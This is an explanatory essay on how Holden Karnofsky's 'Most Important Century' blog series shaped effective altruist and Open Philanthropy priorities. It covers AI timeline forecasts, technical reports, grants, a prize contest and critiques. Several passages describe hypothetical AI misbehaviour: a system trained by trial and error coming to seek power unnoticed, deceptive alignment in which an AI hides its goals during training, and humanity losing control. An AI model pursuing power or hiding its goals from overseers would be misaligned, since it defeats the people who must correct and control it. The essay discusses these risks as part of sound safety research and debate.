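# How the "Most Important Century" essays influenced effective altruist priorities

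## The essays, their author and effective altruism in 2021

Holden Karnofsky published the Most Important Century essays on his blog, Cold Takes, in the summer and autumn of 2021. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could make the 21st century the most important in human history, and that people who want to improve the world were giving this possibility too little attention.

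If the essays changed the movement's priorities, the change should show in how its main funder reasoned about AI, who came to work on AI risk, or how people in the movement ranked AI against problems such as global poverty. These can change independently. For example, a funder can publicly explain a funding decision it made years earlier, and a few hundred readers can change careers without shifting the average ranking.

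### Effective altruism and its causes

The movement's standard introduction, *What is effective altruism?*, describes a project of finding the best ways to help others and putting them into practice. Scholars at Oxford University formalized the idea, and tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries apply it. They share a way of choosing which problems to work on, though they do not agree on a single solution to the world's problems. They look for problems that are large, that extra effort can help solve, and that other people neglect.

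Effective altruists use the term "cause areas" for the broad problems that compete for their money and time. One is global health, where the argument is that donors can save lives cheaply. *What is effective altruism?* puts the average cost of saving a child's life with insecticide-treated bed nets at about $5,500, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life. Another is farm animal welfare, where the argument is that the problem is neglected. Nearly 10 billion animals a year live and die in American factory farms, but advocacy to end the practice gets about $97 million a year, compared with about $5 billion for American pet shelters. AI also looks neglected. According to a count from 2022 or later, only a couple of hundred researchers worked on the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems keep to human values as they match or pass human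 abilities.

Introducing Karnofsky to a general audience, the journalist Ezra Klein (2021) observed in the *Transcript* of their interview that effective altruists tend to end up in two very different places. Some back well-tested ways of saving lives, such as bed nets, and others worry about speculative threats to everyone, including AI. There is no common unit for deciding between these causes, and although researchers can measure the effect of bed nets in a randomised trial, they cannot run one on human extinction.

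Much of the argument for the speculative end comes from longtermism. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *'Longtermism'* (2019), traced the word to his own proposal of October 2017, and later settled on an informal definition, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority. The reasoning is that if future people count as much as people alive today, and there may be enormously more of them, then even slightly improving the odds of a good future can outweigh a large benefit now. But people can also worry about AI risk without accepting longtermism. MacAskill pointed out that someone who thinks extinction is a high risk this century, and that people can do a lot about it, has reason to work on it for the present generation's sake alone. A rise in concern about AI therefore does not by itself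 show that longtermism has spread.

### Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky told Klein that a few years out of college, he and a co-worker, Elie Hassenfeld, wanted to know which charity would help the most people with their money, but could not find a website with the answer. They founded GiveWell in 2007 to publish that information. It recommended charities, such as those distributing bed nets, whose programmes had strong evidence behind them, helped many people per dollar and could use more money.

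Then they met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who wanted to give away their fortune on the same principle. Because the money now came from one family's billions instead of the public's donations, Karnofsky could relax the demand for proof. GiveWell Labs, a project within GiveWell, began by trying to give away $1 million as well as it could under no special criteria. It grew into Open Philanthropy, which was founded in 2014 according to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. (Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) Karnofsky described its approach as "hits-based giving", in which a funder can accept many disappointing grants if an occasional one succeeds on a huge scale.

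On 15 June 2021, two weeks before the series began, Karnofsky (2021) announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Alexander Berger would run the organization with him. Berger took charge of global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and criminal justice reform, among other causes. Karnofsky kept the longtermist side, which covered AI risk, pandemics and efforts to increase the number of people trying to safeguard the long-run future. He therefore also oversaw funding to expand the audience he was writing for.

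Effective altruism depended heavily on Open Philanthropy for money. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that total giving was about $420 million a year, with some 60% passing through Open Philanthropy, 20% through GiveWell and the rest through everyone else. It also estimated that the movement had about 7,400 active members. 80,000 Hours warned that all these figures were very rough, and the one for giving dates from early 2020. Donors seemed committed to eventually giving about $46 billion, of which $22.5 billion was Moskovitz and Tuna's and $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. In 2021, FTX's founders were still giving only millions a year. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karnofsky about the series, the host, Rob Wiblin, told listeners that Open Philanthropy was one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders.

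### The argument

Karnofsky claimed little originality. He credited much of his thinking to Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and acknowledged the general influence of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all of whom had written or talked about advanced AI for years. Many of the essays are readable summaries of longer analyses by other people. His roadmap, *"Most important century" series* (2021), lays out 11 posts, and his summary page, *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021), summarizes them in five points.

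The argument starts from how far technology could eventually go. Karnofsky's main example is "digital people", conscious minds made of software that could be copied, run at different speeds or reset. A civilisation of such people could spread across the galaxy and last for billions of years. It might be free of disease and poverty, or a few people might control the virtual environments and so make their power permanent. Karnofsky thought many readers would accept that something like this could happen one day but consider it too remote to discuss.

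It may not be remote, because growth can feed on itself. On Karnofsky's account, for most of economic history more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This feedback loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when populations began to level off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous. AI could restore the loop if it could come up with ideas. Karnofsky called this kind of AI PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement.

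Karnofsky defined PASTA in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* as AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement. It could be one system or many working together, and it could be narrower than the "artificial general intelligence" usually debated. In 2021, computers already helped with research, but human minds remained the bottleneck, and the human population grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves. If they were also as good as people at finding better and cheaper ways to make PASTA systems, each generation would increase the number of researchers in the next. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that advances one might expect to take 100,000 years could then take ten years, or even one.

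He also gave a reason to fear such systems. Developers would probably train them by trial and error, rewarding good results while understanding little of what went on inside. If a system got a positive signal whenever it gained control of more electric power, because that often goes along with technical progress or profit, it might come to pursue electric power for its own sake, and nobody might notice until the system had become quite powerful. Karnofsky and others in the field call AI misaligned when it pursues objectives of its own that are at odds with human ones.

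Karnofsky's forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. His argument depends on one form of it, PASTA. In the roadmap he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These are his own judgements, based mainly on a framework from Open Philanthropy's technical reports that compares the computing power needed to train AI with the computing that brains do. He acknowledged that no expert consensus supported or contradicted the forecasts, because no field of experts studied the question.

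These forecasts sound wild, and Karnofsky (2021) wrote in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that this was probably the biggest single reason for his own earlier doubts. His answer is that the rival views are wild too. Even on the most ordinary-looking view, in which growth simply continues at 2% a year, the world economy would multiply by about 10⁷⁰ in 8,200 years, to roughly one present-day world economy for every atom in the galaxy. So growth has to slow at some point. If it slows now and never picks up again, people alive today are living at the end of the fastest growth there will ever be. If humanity spreads through the galaxy but waits 100,000 years to begin, the present still falls in the tiny fraction of time in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up. Karnofsky used this point to lower the burden of proof, because a reader who accepts that the era is strange on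 any view has less reason to reject the forecasts for sounding strange.

The summary's last point is that society is not ready. In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky declined to call readers to action because it was often unclear which actions would help and which would do harm. An earlier essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), had described two frames with different priorities. The "caution" frame emphasizes avoiding misaligned AI, while the "competition" frame emphasizes keeping people with questionable values from gaining undue influence, and people who hold it are tempted to act at once. How much weight each frame deserves depends on how hard the alignment problem is, which nobody knew.

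The series ends with a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action. Karnofsky asked readers to take whatever steps looked robustly good, and otherwise to put themselves in a position to act when the time came. He suggested learning about AI and related areas of policy, moving their careers towards relevant work as chances arose, and meeting others with the same interest. He thought the effective altruism community was the best place to meet them. He also linked to a form where readers could leave their details in case he or a grantee later needed someone like them.

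### Chronology

The essays came out over about three months, and Karnofsky took the argument to podcasts before and after the last of them appeared.

- **30 June 2021.** Karnofsky posted the roadmap on Cold Takes. The blog owed its name to his habit, explained in its *First Post* (2021), of writing most pieces at least a month before posting them.
- **13 July.** The first essay, on why all views of the future are wild, went up on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.
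- **2 August.** The thesis reached the general press: the South African site TechCentral ran an agency column, *The future will be stranger than we think* (2021), that took up Karnofsky's idea.
- **10 August.** Karnofsky published the essay that introduced PASTA.
- **August.** 80,000 Hours released the first part of a long interview about the series.
- **3 September.** Karnofsky (2021), in *The Most Important Century*, reposted the roadmap on the Effective Altruism Forum as the introduction to the whole sequence.
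- **14 September.** The essay on caution and competition appeared, and Karnofsky put up the summary page ten days later.
- **5 October.** The New York Times published the interview with Klein, who found some of the predictions hard to believe but thought them worth entertaining.

A second set of essays followed in 2022 and 2023. Karnofsky admitted in *Implications of The Most Important Century* that the original series had relatively little to say about what people could do. The new one was meant to be much more specific, with misaligned AI as a central theme. It opened with "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" and grew more practical, and by February 2023 the original call to vigilance had become much closer to a call to action. According to episode dates on the podcast site Chartable, a piece on spreading messages about AI risk came out on 25 January 2023, followed by one on jobs on 10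 February and one on what AI companies could do on 20 February.

Three days after the piece on AI companies, Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety* that he would begin his leave on 8 March to explore working directly on AI safety, starting with safety standards for AI companies. He now thought that transformative AI might arrive within the decade, though he did not put the chance above 50%. When commenters asked about conflicts of interest, he replied that his wife was president and co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic and had pledged to donate 80% of her equity in it, though the pledge was not legally binding.

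Karnofsky did not return as co-chief executive. He became Director of AI Strategy on 27 July 2023 (Karnofsky 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*) and left Open Philanthropy on 29 April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Berger credited him with changing his mind and leading the organisation to put substantially more weight on avoiding global catastrophic risks than it had at first (Berger 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*). In August 2025, he discussed the thesis again on Spencer Greenberg's podcast (Greenberg 2025, *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*). He was then on the technical staff of Anthropic, according to the episode summary by Podcasts Distilled.

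## How Open Philanthropy put its reasoning about AI in public

When Karnofsky began the series, Open Philanthropy was already acting on the essays' conclusion. He told 80,000 Hours in August 2021 that its longtermist team had for a while been making very large decisions about money and talent on the hypothesis that this could be the most important century. The reasoning existed only in informal conversations, whiteboard sketches and Google Docs. Sceptics had nothing to read and criticise, and Karnofsky thought it "very unhealthy" to bet so much on unpublished reasoning. Open Philanthropy first funded work on AI risk before the essays appeared, so they can at most have influenced what it and others did afterwards.

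Around 2019, Open Philanthropy started a research programme called worldview investigations to write up its staff's most important beliefs. The reports were long and technical so that sceptics could engage with them properly. Several were public by 2021, but Karnofsky admitted that an interested layperson would struggle with them and that it was not obvious how they fitted together. He wrote the series to join them into one argument. He also thought the team was held back because so few people shared its view of what mattered most, and hoped that giving people something to read would help.

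The forecasts in the reports mattered because the team justified its spending by claiming there was a really good chance of living in the most important century, and evidence about AI could undermine that claim. Karnofsky was not sure that a 0.1% chance would justify much of the same work, though one could argue that it would.

*AI Timelines*, one of the last essays, describes the same years as an attempt to disprove the hypothesis. Karnofsky and his colleagues first took it to AI researchers and economists, but could not state the case clearly enough for anyone to refute it, because their ideas were still vague and they had not established the key facts. They then produced the reports and commissioned outside experts to review them. Karnofsky thought the hypothesis had survived, and he believed it more strongly than before. Publishing the series was the next test, because a better-known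 claim attracts more criticism.

This was a real test, but Open Philanthropy was not neutral. Its staff wrote the reports, it commissioned the reviews, and it had already committed money on the assumption that the hypothesis was likely enough to act on. Karnofsky told readers that many of the reports came from Open Philanthropy and that he was its co-chief executive. On the series' landing page, *Most Important Century*, he credited his conviction to the worldview investigations team's research and to discussion within effective altruism.

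### The technical reports

Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough. Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, drew on Carlsmith's analysis to compare AI models with brains, and the series took the figure from her work.

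Cotra asked when someone could afford to train an AI model on the scale of a human brain to do the hardest things people do. She estimated about a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. Karnofsky devoted an essay to her method, which he called "biological anchors", and considered its forecast the most informative available.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) presented one way to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, using as little information about AI as possible. Karnofsky explained the idea in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* by imagining a person who goes into isolation when work on AI begins. Each year this person learns only how long people have been trying, how much effort they have put in, and that they have not yet succeeded. By Davidson's default count, people started trying in 1956, so the coming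 decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made. If they had instead been failing for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would look unlikely. Davidson's best guesses for the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

Karnofsky used these numbers as a starting point, before looking at the details of AI. He described them as lower than his own odds, "but not much lower". That is accurate for 2036, where his figure was just over 10%, but for 2100 he gave about two-thirds, more than three times Davidson's best guess. Most of his confidence about the century therefore had to come from other evidence, mainly Cotra's.

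Two more reports deal with economic growth. David Roodman fitted a model to 12,000 years of data to see what would happen if the long-run trend continued. The model projects that growth would become explosive between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky cited it in three essays to show that steady growth of a few percent a year is not the historical norm, but he warned against relying too heavily on its projection.

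In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) assessed Roodman's model and compared it with other ways of forecasting growth. He defined explosive growth as 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years, and put the chance that AI causes this by 2100 at 10% or more. He reached that figure roughly by multiplying a chance of over 30% that human-level AI arrives in time by a chance of over one in three that explosive growth follows. He also gave at least a 25% chance that growth slows, with the economy doubling only about every 50 years by 2100. In the table of forecasts in *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky quoted Davidson's conclusion that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century, but left out his probabilities for explosive growth and for a slowdown.

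In his other report, Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects. In 2021 he put it at about 5% by 2070, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. This report is not in Karnofsky's table, which covers only timing. The series deals with this danger mainly in the essay on PASTA and in a guest essay by Cotra on why alignment could be difficult.

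Karnofsky cited the outside reviews as a reason to take the reports seriously. Machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed Davidson's report on growth, and academics who work on uncertainty and probability reviewed Davidson's other report. Some reviewers disagreed with important points, though Karnofsky did not think the reports contradicted any clear expert consensus. Roodman's report and a study of past AI hype that Karnofsky also used had no outside review.

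*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, written by a team in a contest for critics, examined whether Karnofsky's odds followed from the Open Philanthropy reports behind them. It concluded that the odds seemed reasonable in light of the reports, and that credible experts had reviewed all but two of them. The first finding supports Karnofsky's reading of the reports, but his odds could still be wrong if the reports are wrong.

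Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, reviewed Cotra's draft in April 2020. His main objection was to its ecumenical approach, which gives weight to several different methods. Readers of the series could not see his review until it became public in September 2022, when a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, drew attention to it.

### From Cotra's draft to Karnofsky's odds

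Cotra compared the cost of training a transformative AI model with the amount AI developers could afford to spend. The cost depends partly on the model's size, which she assumed to be about ten times that of a human brain, in case AI models use their size less efficiently. The cost also depends on the task, because models learn by trial and error. A million tries cost far less if each takes a second than if each takes a month.

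On these assumptions, training such a model on the most demanding tasks would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. But computing power was getting cheaper, algorithms were improving, and developers might one day be able to spend $1 trillion or more on training. The forecast depends on when developers could afford the training.

The hardest part is deciding which tasks the model has to practise. If it can write a good next sentence, it may be able to write a whole essay one sentence at a time, in which case it doesn't need to practise on a million whole essays. The technical reviewers found this choice the most contentious part of the analysis. Cotra spread her probabilities over several possible answers. In one, training repeats the work of natural selection and takes as much computation as all animals in history have done. According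 to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, she reserved 10% of her probability for the possibility that every answer was much too low.

When Cotra put her report online in September 2020, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux", that there might well be errors, and that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view (*Draft report on AI timelines*, 2020). She asked people not to share it widely in forms that lose the detail, such as by posting the main charts on social media. She later recalled that the model had given about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of 2050 (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, 2022).

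Karnofsky's summary for laypeople, *Forecasting transformative AI*, came out eleven months after the draft report, reproduced one of its charts and kept many of its qualifications. He wrote that the method needs many uncertain assumptions, which makes it less reliable, and that it lacks the decades of expert work behind climate models. He also warned that it treats computing power as the bottleneck, when researchers might find it prohibitively difficult to set up the huge number of tries a model would need. He repeated the report's judgement that the method probably overstates the chance of transformative AI arriving in the next few years and understates the chance of it arriving more than 50 years out.

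Karnofsky included fewer of these warnings in *AI Timelines*, where he put all the forecasts together. He gave Cotra's report one row of a table, with three probabilities, and did not mention that it was a draft, that she had called the numbers unsettled, or that she had said they were not yet Open Philanthropy's view. The blogger Scott Alexander noticed a similar tension in *Biological Anchors*. Open Philanthropy called the report informal, but Alexander thought it likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

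Karnofsky used Cotra's model to limit the range of reasonable opinion about AI timelines, not to generate his own odds. By 2060, on her projections, developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing, and they would also have had 40 years to solve other problems. His follow-up for sceptics, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he had heard. The model treats transformative AI as the product of one enormous training run, and he thought developers would almost certainly not build it that way. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy and gradually take on broader work.

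He then arrived at the series' headline odds by asking how surprised he would be if nobody had developed transformative AI by 2060. His own answer was at least mildly surprised. On most topics he would express that as a 60–65% chance of it being developed by then, but he lowered the figure to about 50% because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof. He could sympathise with anyone who said 25% or 75%. For 2100 he chose about two-thirds and could sympathise with anything from one-third to 90%.

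The table compares Cotra's estimate at each stage with Davidson's starting point.

| Forecast | By 2036 | Even odds | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate in 2020 | about 15% | about 2050 | about 80% |
| Cotra's estimate as Karnofsky reported it | more than 10% | about 2055 | about 80% |
| Karnofsky's own odds | more than 10% | about 2060 | about two-thirds |
| Davidson's starting point | 8% | after 2100 | 20% |

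Karnofsky left out some of Cotra's qualifications, but he did not exaggerate her numbers, and his own odds were lower than hers. By August 2022 the gap had widened, because Cotra had moved her median earlier, to about 2040, while the series had given even odds by about 2060.

### Research questions and prizes

Five months after the series ended, Karnofsky (2022) published *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, which listed 11 questions he still needed answered about alignment, strategy and how quickly AI would transform the world. He estimated that fewer than 20 people across all multi-person organisations worked full-time on such questions.

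He chose questions whose answers could help funders decide what to do. The first was how difficult alignment would be, which the series had left open in weighing caution against competition. If someone showed that it was very hard, funders could spend heavily on convincing people of this. If it turned out to be easier, they could pay to speed up AI development in the countries or companies most likely to use it wisely, so acting on the wrong answer could do harm. He also asked what alignment result could be defined well enough to justify offering $1 billion for it, and how longtermist funders should invest. They controlled tens of billions of dollars, and he thought one extra percentage point of return a year could easily be worth over $1 billion within a decade.

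The list shows that the series left much unsettled for Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it. He was convinced that AI was the most important problem, but he expected to find relatively few well-targeted ways to spend money on it until the research advanced.

Karnofsky wanted newcomers to try working on AI alignment. He believed that a talented and dedicated generalist with no background in AI could become one of the 25 people with the broadest knowledge of alignment within a year. He suggested a series of tests, which began with picturing a day's work on a question. The next steps were some background reading, an actual day's work, and then four weeks with at least 60 hours of focused progress. He expected most people to drop out before the four-week stage.

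Open Philanthropy later paid people to challenge its views. The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by FTX's founders, had announced a prize competition in September 2022 for work that tested its assumptions about AI, but the competition ended when FTX collapsed. Late that year, Open Philanthropy (2022) announced its own contest, saying it wanted to keep testing its arguments. Open Philanthropy (2023) published the rules the following March, offering six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, for a total of $225,000. It hoped the contest would encourage people who had started work for the Future Fund's competition to publish it.

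Entrants had to estimate either the chance that someone develops artificial general intelligence by January 2043 or the chance that, if it arrives by 2070, humanity then loses control of it and suffers an existential catastrophe.

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees from both the longtermist and the global health sides. Their names were secret so that entrants could not tailor their entries to one judge's beliefs. Before the contest, the judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% on the first question and from about 5% to about 50% on the second. Two-thirds of the marks were for raising considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest were for clarifying the concepts behind them.

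The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named the winners:

- **$50,000 each:** Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not expecting advanced AI within 30 years; and Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly outrun its alignment.
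- **$37,500 each:** David Wheaton, who put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goals during training, below 1%; and Zach Freitas-Groff, who estimated the risk from comparable past cases.
- **$25,000 each:** Michael Cohen, who argued that training AI to imitate people is probably safe from an existential point of view; and Alex Bates, who examined how uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk.

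At least four of the six winning entries argued against an alarming forecast or against a common argument for one, so the judges were willing to reward disagreement. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, and called the tournament the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had not funded the tournament, though in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research.

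It is harder to tell whether the contest changed anyone's mind. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. Changing beliefs was the main judging criterion, but Schukraft did not report how much any judge's estimates had changed.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy's grants might show whether the series changed what it did. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger reported over $400 million in recommended grants for 2021, the year of the series, compared with their forecast of over $200 million. The large increase they itemised was in global health, where support for GiveWell's recommendations rose from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021. That left roughly $100 million for AI, pandemics, farm animals, scientific research, criminal justice and effective altruism.

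They did not give a total for AI risk. They reported continued support for two policy centres, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They also listed major grants to Redwood Research, which works on alignment, and to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI and computing.

The balance looks different in 2022. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger reported over $650 million in grants, more than in any earlier year, and said longtermist grantmaking had expanded significantly. Open Philanthropy gave $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations, less than the $500 million it had tentatively planned, because a fall in the stock market had reduced its assets and it had become more selective about spending on global health.

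Grants outside GiveWell's recommendations therefore grew from about $100 million to about $300 million in a year, but this is a poor measure of spending on AI. In 2022 Open Philanthropy ran a $150 million challenge to fund programmes at other foundations, which it judged by its global health standards. If the annual total includes that money, the challenge accounts for about half of the $300 million. The rest was again spread over many causes. Berger did not give a total for AI risk either. He reported that about 30% of all Open Philanthropy's funding through 2022 had gone to longtermist causes and 70% to global health and wellbeing, but that split combines the years before and after the series, and AI was only part of the longtermist share.

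Neither annual review cites the series as a reason for changing how Open Philanthropy divided its money. In the review of 2021, Karnofsky and Berger listed it under "other published work" and described it as an argument that incorporated much of Open Philanthropy's research. The review of 2022 does not mention the series, though it notes that Karnofsky and two colleagues were still writing their blogs. Staff linked the underlying research to Open Philanthropy's grants much more directly. Davidson wrote that his work on growth was relevant to how much Open Philanthropy should prioritise AI over other causes, and Karnofsky wrote that many of the reports were meant to inform longtermist grantmaking.

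Berger explained the growth in longtermist spending in practical terms. A shortage of good opportunities had been the main limit on it, he wrote, but by 2022 the longtermist fields had matured enough to use more money. Open Philanthropy's available assets had also lost almost half their value over the year, which made it clearer that money for one cause meant less for another. In the autumn of 2022, a year after the series ended, Open Philanthropy decided to reconsider how it divided money between the two sides, and it expected to have a new policy by the end of 2023.

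If longtermist spending depended on finding good projects and people to run them, the essays could have increased it indirectly by bringing more people into AI safety, even without changing anyone's mind at Open Philanthropy.

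## Objections to how the essays define and argue their main claim

Open Philanthropy's contest paid for challenges to its views on when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Other critics objected to the title of the series. "Most important century" compares this century with all others, so it needs an argument that no other century matters as much, in addition to the forecast that AI will transform the world by 2100.

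The fullest criticism from inside effective altruism was Spencer Becker-Kahn's 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Becker-Kahn had read drafts of the essays as a new member of a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and at times received support from Open Philanthropy while working on the critique. Becker-Kahn argued that Karnofsky had stated his thesis too loosely for anyone to disprove it.

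### "Most important" and "could"

Becker-Kahn wanted Karnofsky to state a criterion for calling a century the most important. Karnofsky could have defined importance as a quantity, estimated it for different centuries and argued that it is highest in this one, or he could have set a condition that a century either meets or doesn't. Without either, a critic cannot say exactly where the argument fails.

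Karnofsky explained what he meant in the introduction to the sequence. He claimed that new technologies will probably end the time when humans as we know them are the main force in world events, and that whatever takes over will then build highly stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. A companion page, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, uses these claims to define two versions of his thesis. In the weaker version, this century is the most important for humanity because it is the best chance people will have to shape what comes after them. In the stronger version, it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy because enough of the future's values get "locked in" now. Karnofsky gave the weaker version at least even odds of being true, and the stronger at least 25%, if something like PASTA arrives this century.

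These definitions give reasons why this century might matter, but no way to measure its importance against another century's. Becker-Kahn also noticed that the weaker definition includes the words "due to the transition", so it already contains part of the argument for the claim.

Karnofsky came close to a usable criterion in a footnote. Earlier centuries also affected the far future, and a reader suggested that the world wars or the Cold War might have offered better chances to influence how AI turns out. Karnofsky replied that the effects of actions taken then were too chaotic and unpredictable. By this reasoning, a century's importance depends on how well people can foresee and steer the future, rather than on how much their actions affect it. If he had stated this criterion first and then compared centuries by it, he would have answered much of this objection.

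"Could" is harder to defend, because its strength varies across the series. Karnofsky wrote on the Cold Takes summary page that this "could be" the most important century, and in the introduction that there is a good chance it is. In the closing essay, he wrote that the series had argued for "a high probability" of PASTA, a productivity explosion and the seed of a galaxy-wide civilisation within decades. In the essay on the burden of proof, he put the probability that the title is true "in one sense or another" at 15–30%. Becker-Kahn objected that such numbers appear late and unsystematically, which leaves readers to assume that "could" means however convinced they happen to feel.

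Readers have to piece together how the figure was derived. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI this century at about two-thirds. He gave at least a 50% chance that humans would then stop being the main force in world events and, if they did, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy.

- **Weaker meaning:** 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or about 33%.
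- **Stronger meaning:** 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%.

The 15–30% range roughly spans the probabilities of two different claims, but it is easy to misread as uncertainty about one. "A high probability" fits the two-thirds chance of transformative AI, but hardly fits the one-in-six figure. Becker-Kahn's point about vague claims applies here, because many people who would agree that "this could be the most important century" would reject any precise version of that claim.

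### The base rate

A more damaging objection is older than the series. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history", but gave almost no argument for it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) made the idea precise enough to assess. He called a time influential if a unit of resources spent directly on doing good, rather than invested, can be expected to do a great deal of good. He then asked whether people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He had posted an earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, in September 2019, and named Karnofsky among the people who had most influenced that post.

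MacAskill starts from the idea that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. For example, a random person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the 100 funniest people there. Similarly, if 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential people is one in 100 million.

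Karnofsky applied the same argument to centuries, and said it was close to his biggest past hesitation. Depending on who counts as human, people have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is about as long as the past, a given century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. But the series describes civilisations lasting billions of years, or tens of millions of centuries, which lowers the chance to below 1 in 10,000,000.

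To raise the probability that this is the most important century from one in 10,000,000 to 15%, the evidence would have to be about 1.8 million times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this ratio the Bayes factor, and it equals the final odds divided by the starting odds. A probability of 15% is odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.176, and a probability of one in 10,000,000 is odds of about 0.0000001.

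| Starting probability | Bayes factor needed for 15% | Bayes factor needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | about 1.8 million | about 4.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 18,000 | about 43,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 180 | about 430 |

MacAskill estimated that a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for a significant result, raises the odds of a hypothesis by a factor of around 3. It would take about 13 independent trials that all agreed to reach a factor of 1.8 million. People instead have informal arguments about the future, which few outside critics had examined closely when MacAskill was writing.

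Evidence often raises the probability of a claim by an enormous factor. Anyone who deals out a shuffled pack of cards rightly ends up believing in one order out of about 10⁶⁸. But if the cards come out in perfect sequence, the more likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thought the hinge claim was "fishy" in the same way, because poor reasoning would also produce it. People see the importance of what is happening around them more easily than that of distant events, and those who want more done about extinction have a motive to find the risk high. His example of someone overrating the present is Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher who urged his ruler to conquer the rival lords because such a moment came once in ten thousand ages.

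The rate at which people are wrongly convinced limits how much any argument can raise the odds of its conclusion. If arguments of this sort wrongly convince people once in every 1,000 cases, being convinced by one can raise those odds by a factor of at most 1,000, however good the argument seems. A factor of 1.8 million would require people to be wrong less than once in 1.8 million cases, and nobody reasons that reliably about the far future.

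Karnofsky's general answer was that some people presumably do live in the most important century, and that we should distrust any way of thinking that would reliably lead them to deny it. I doubt this would persuade many sceptics, because a rule that is wrong about one century and right about ten million others is a pretty good rule. His stronger answer was to dispute the starting point.

### When an unusual era counts as evidence

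The prior of 1 in 10,000,000 treats every century alike, although we already know a good deal about this one. We can legitimately use that knowledge if it makes this century more likely to be the decisive one and does not depend on the forecasts about AI. Becker-Kahn accepted this form of argument, which is that if we know B is true, we should use the probability of A given B, and that this can be far higher than the probability of A alone.

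The critique denied that Karnofsky had made such an argument. He had listed signs that we live in a "wild" time and asked readers to be more open to wild claims, which does not follow. Uncertainty about when AI will arrive can push the date later as easily as earlier. If anything, it makes it more important to have arguments that the date cannot be very far off. (Karnofsky did offer one, in his use of Cotra's model to bound the range of reasonable dates.)

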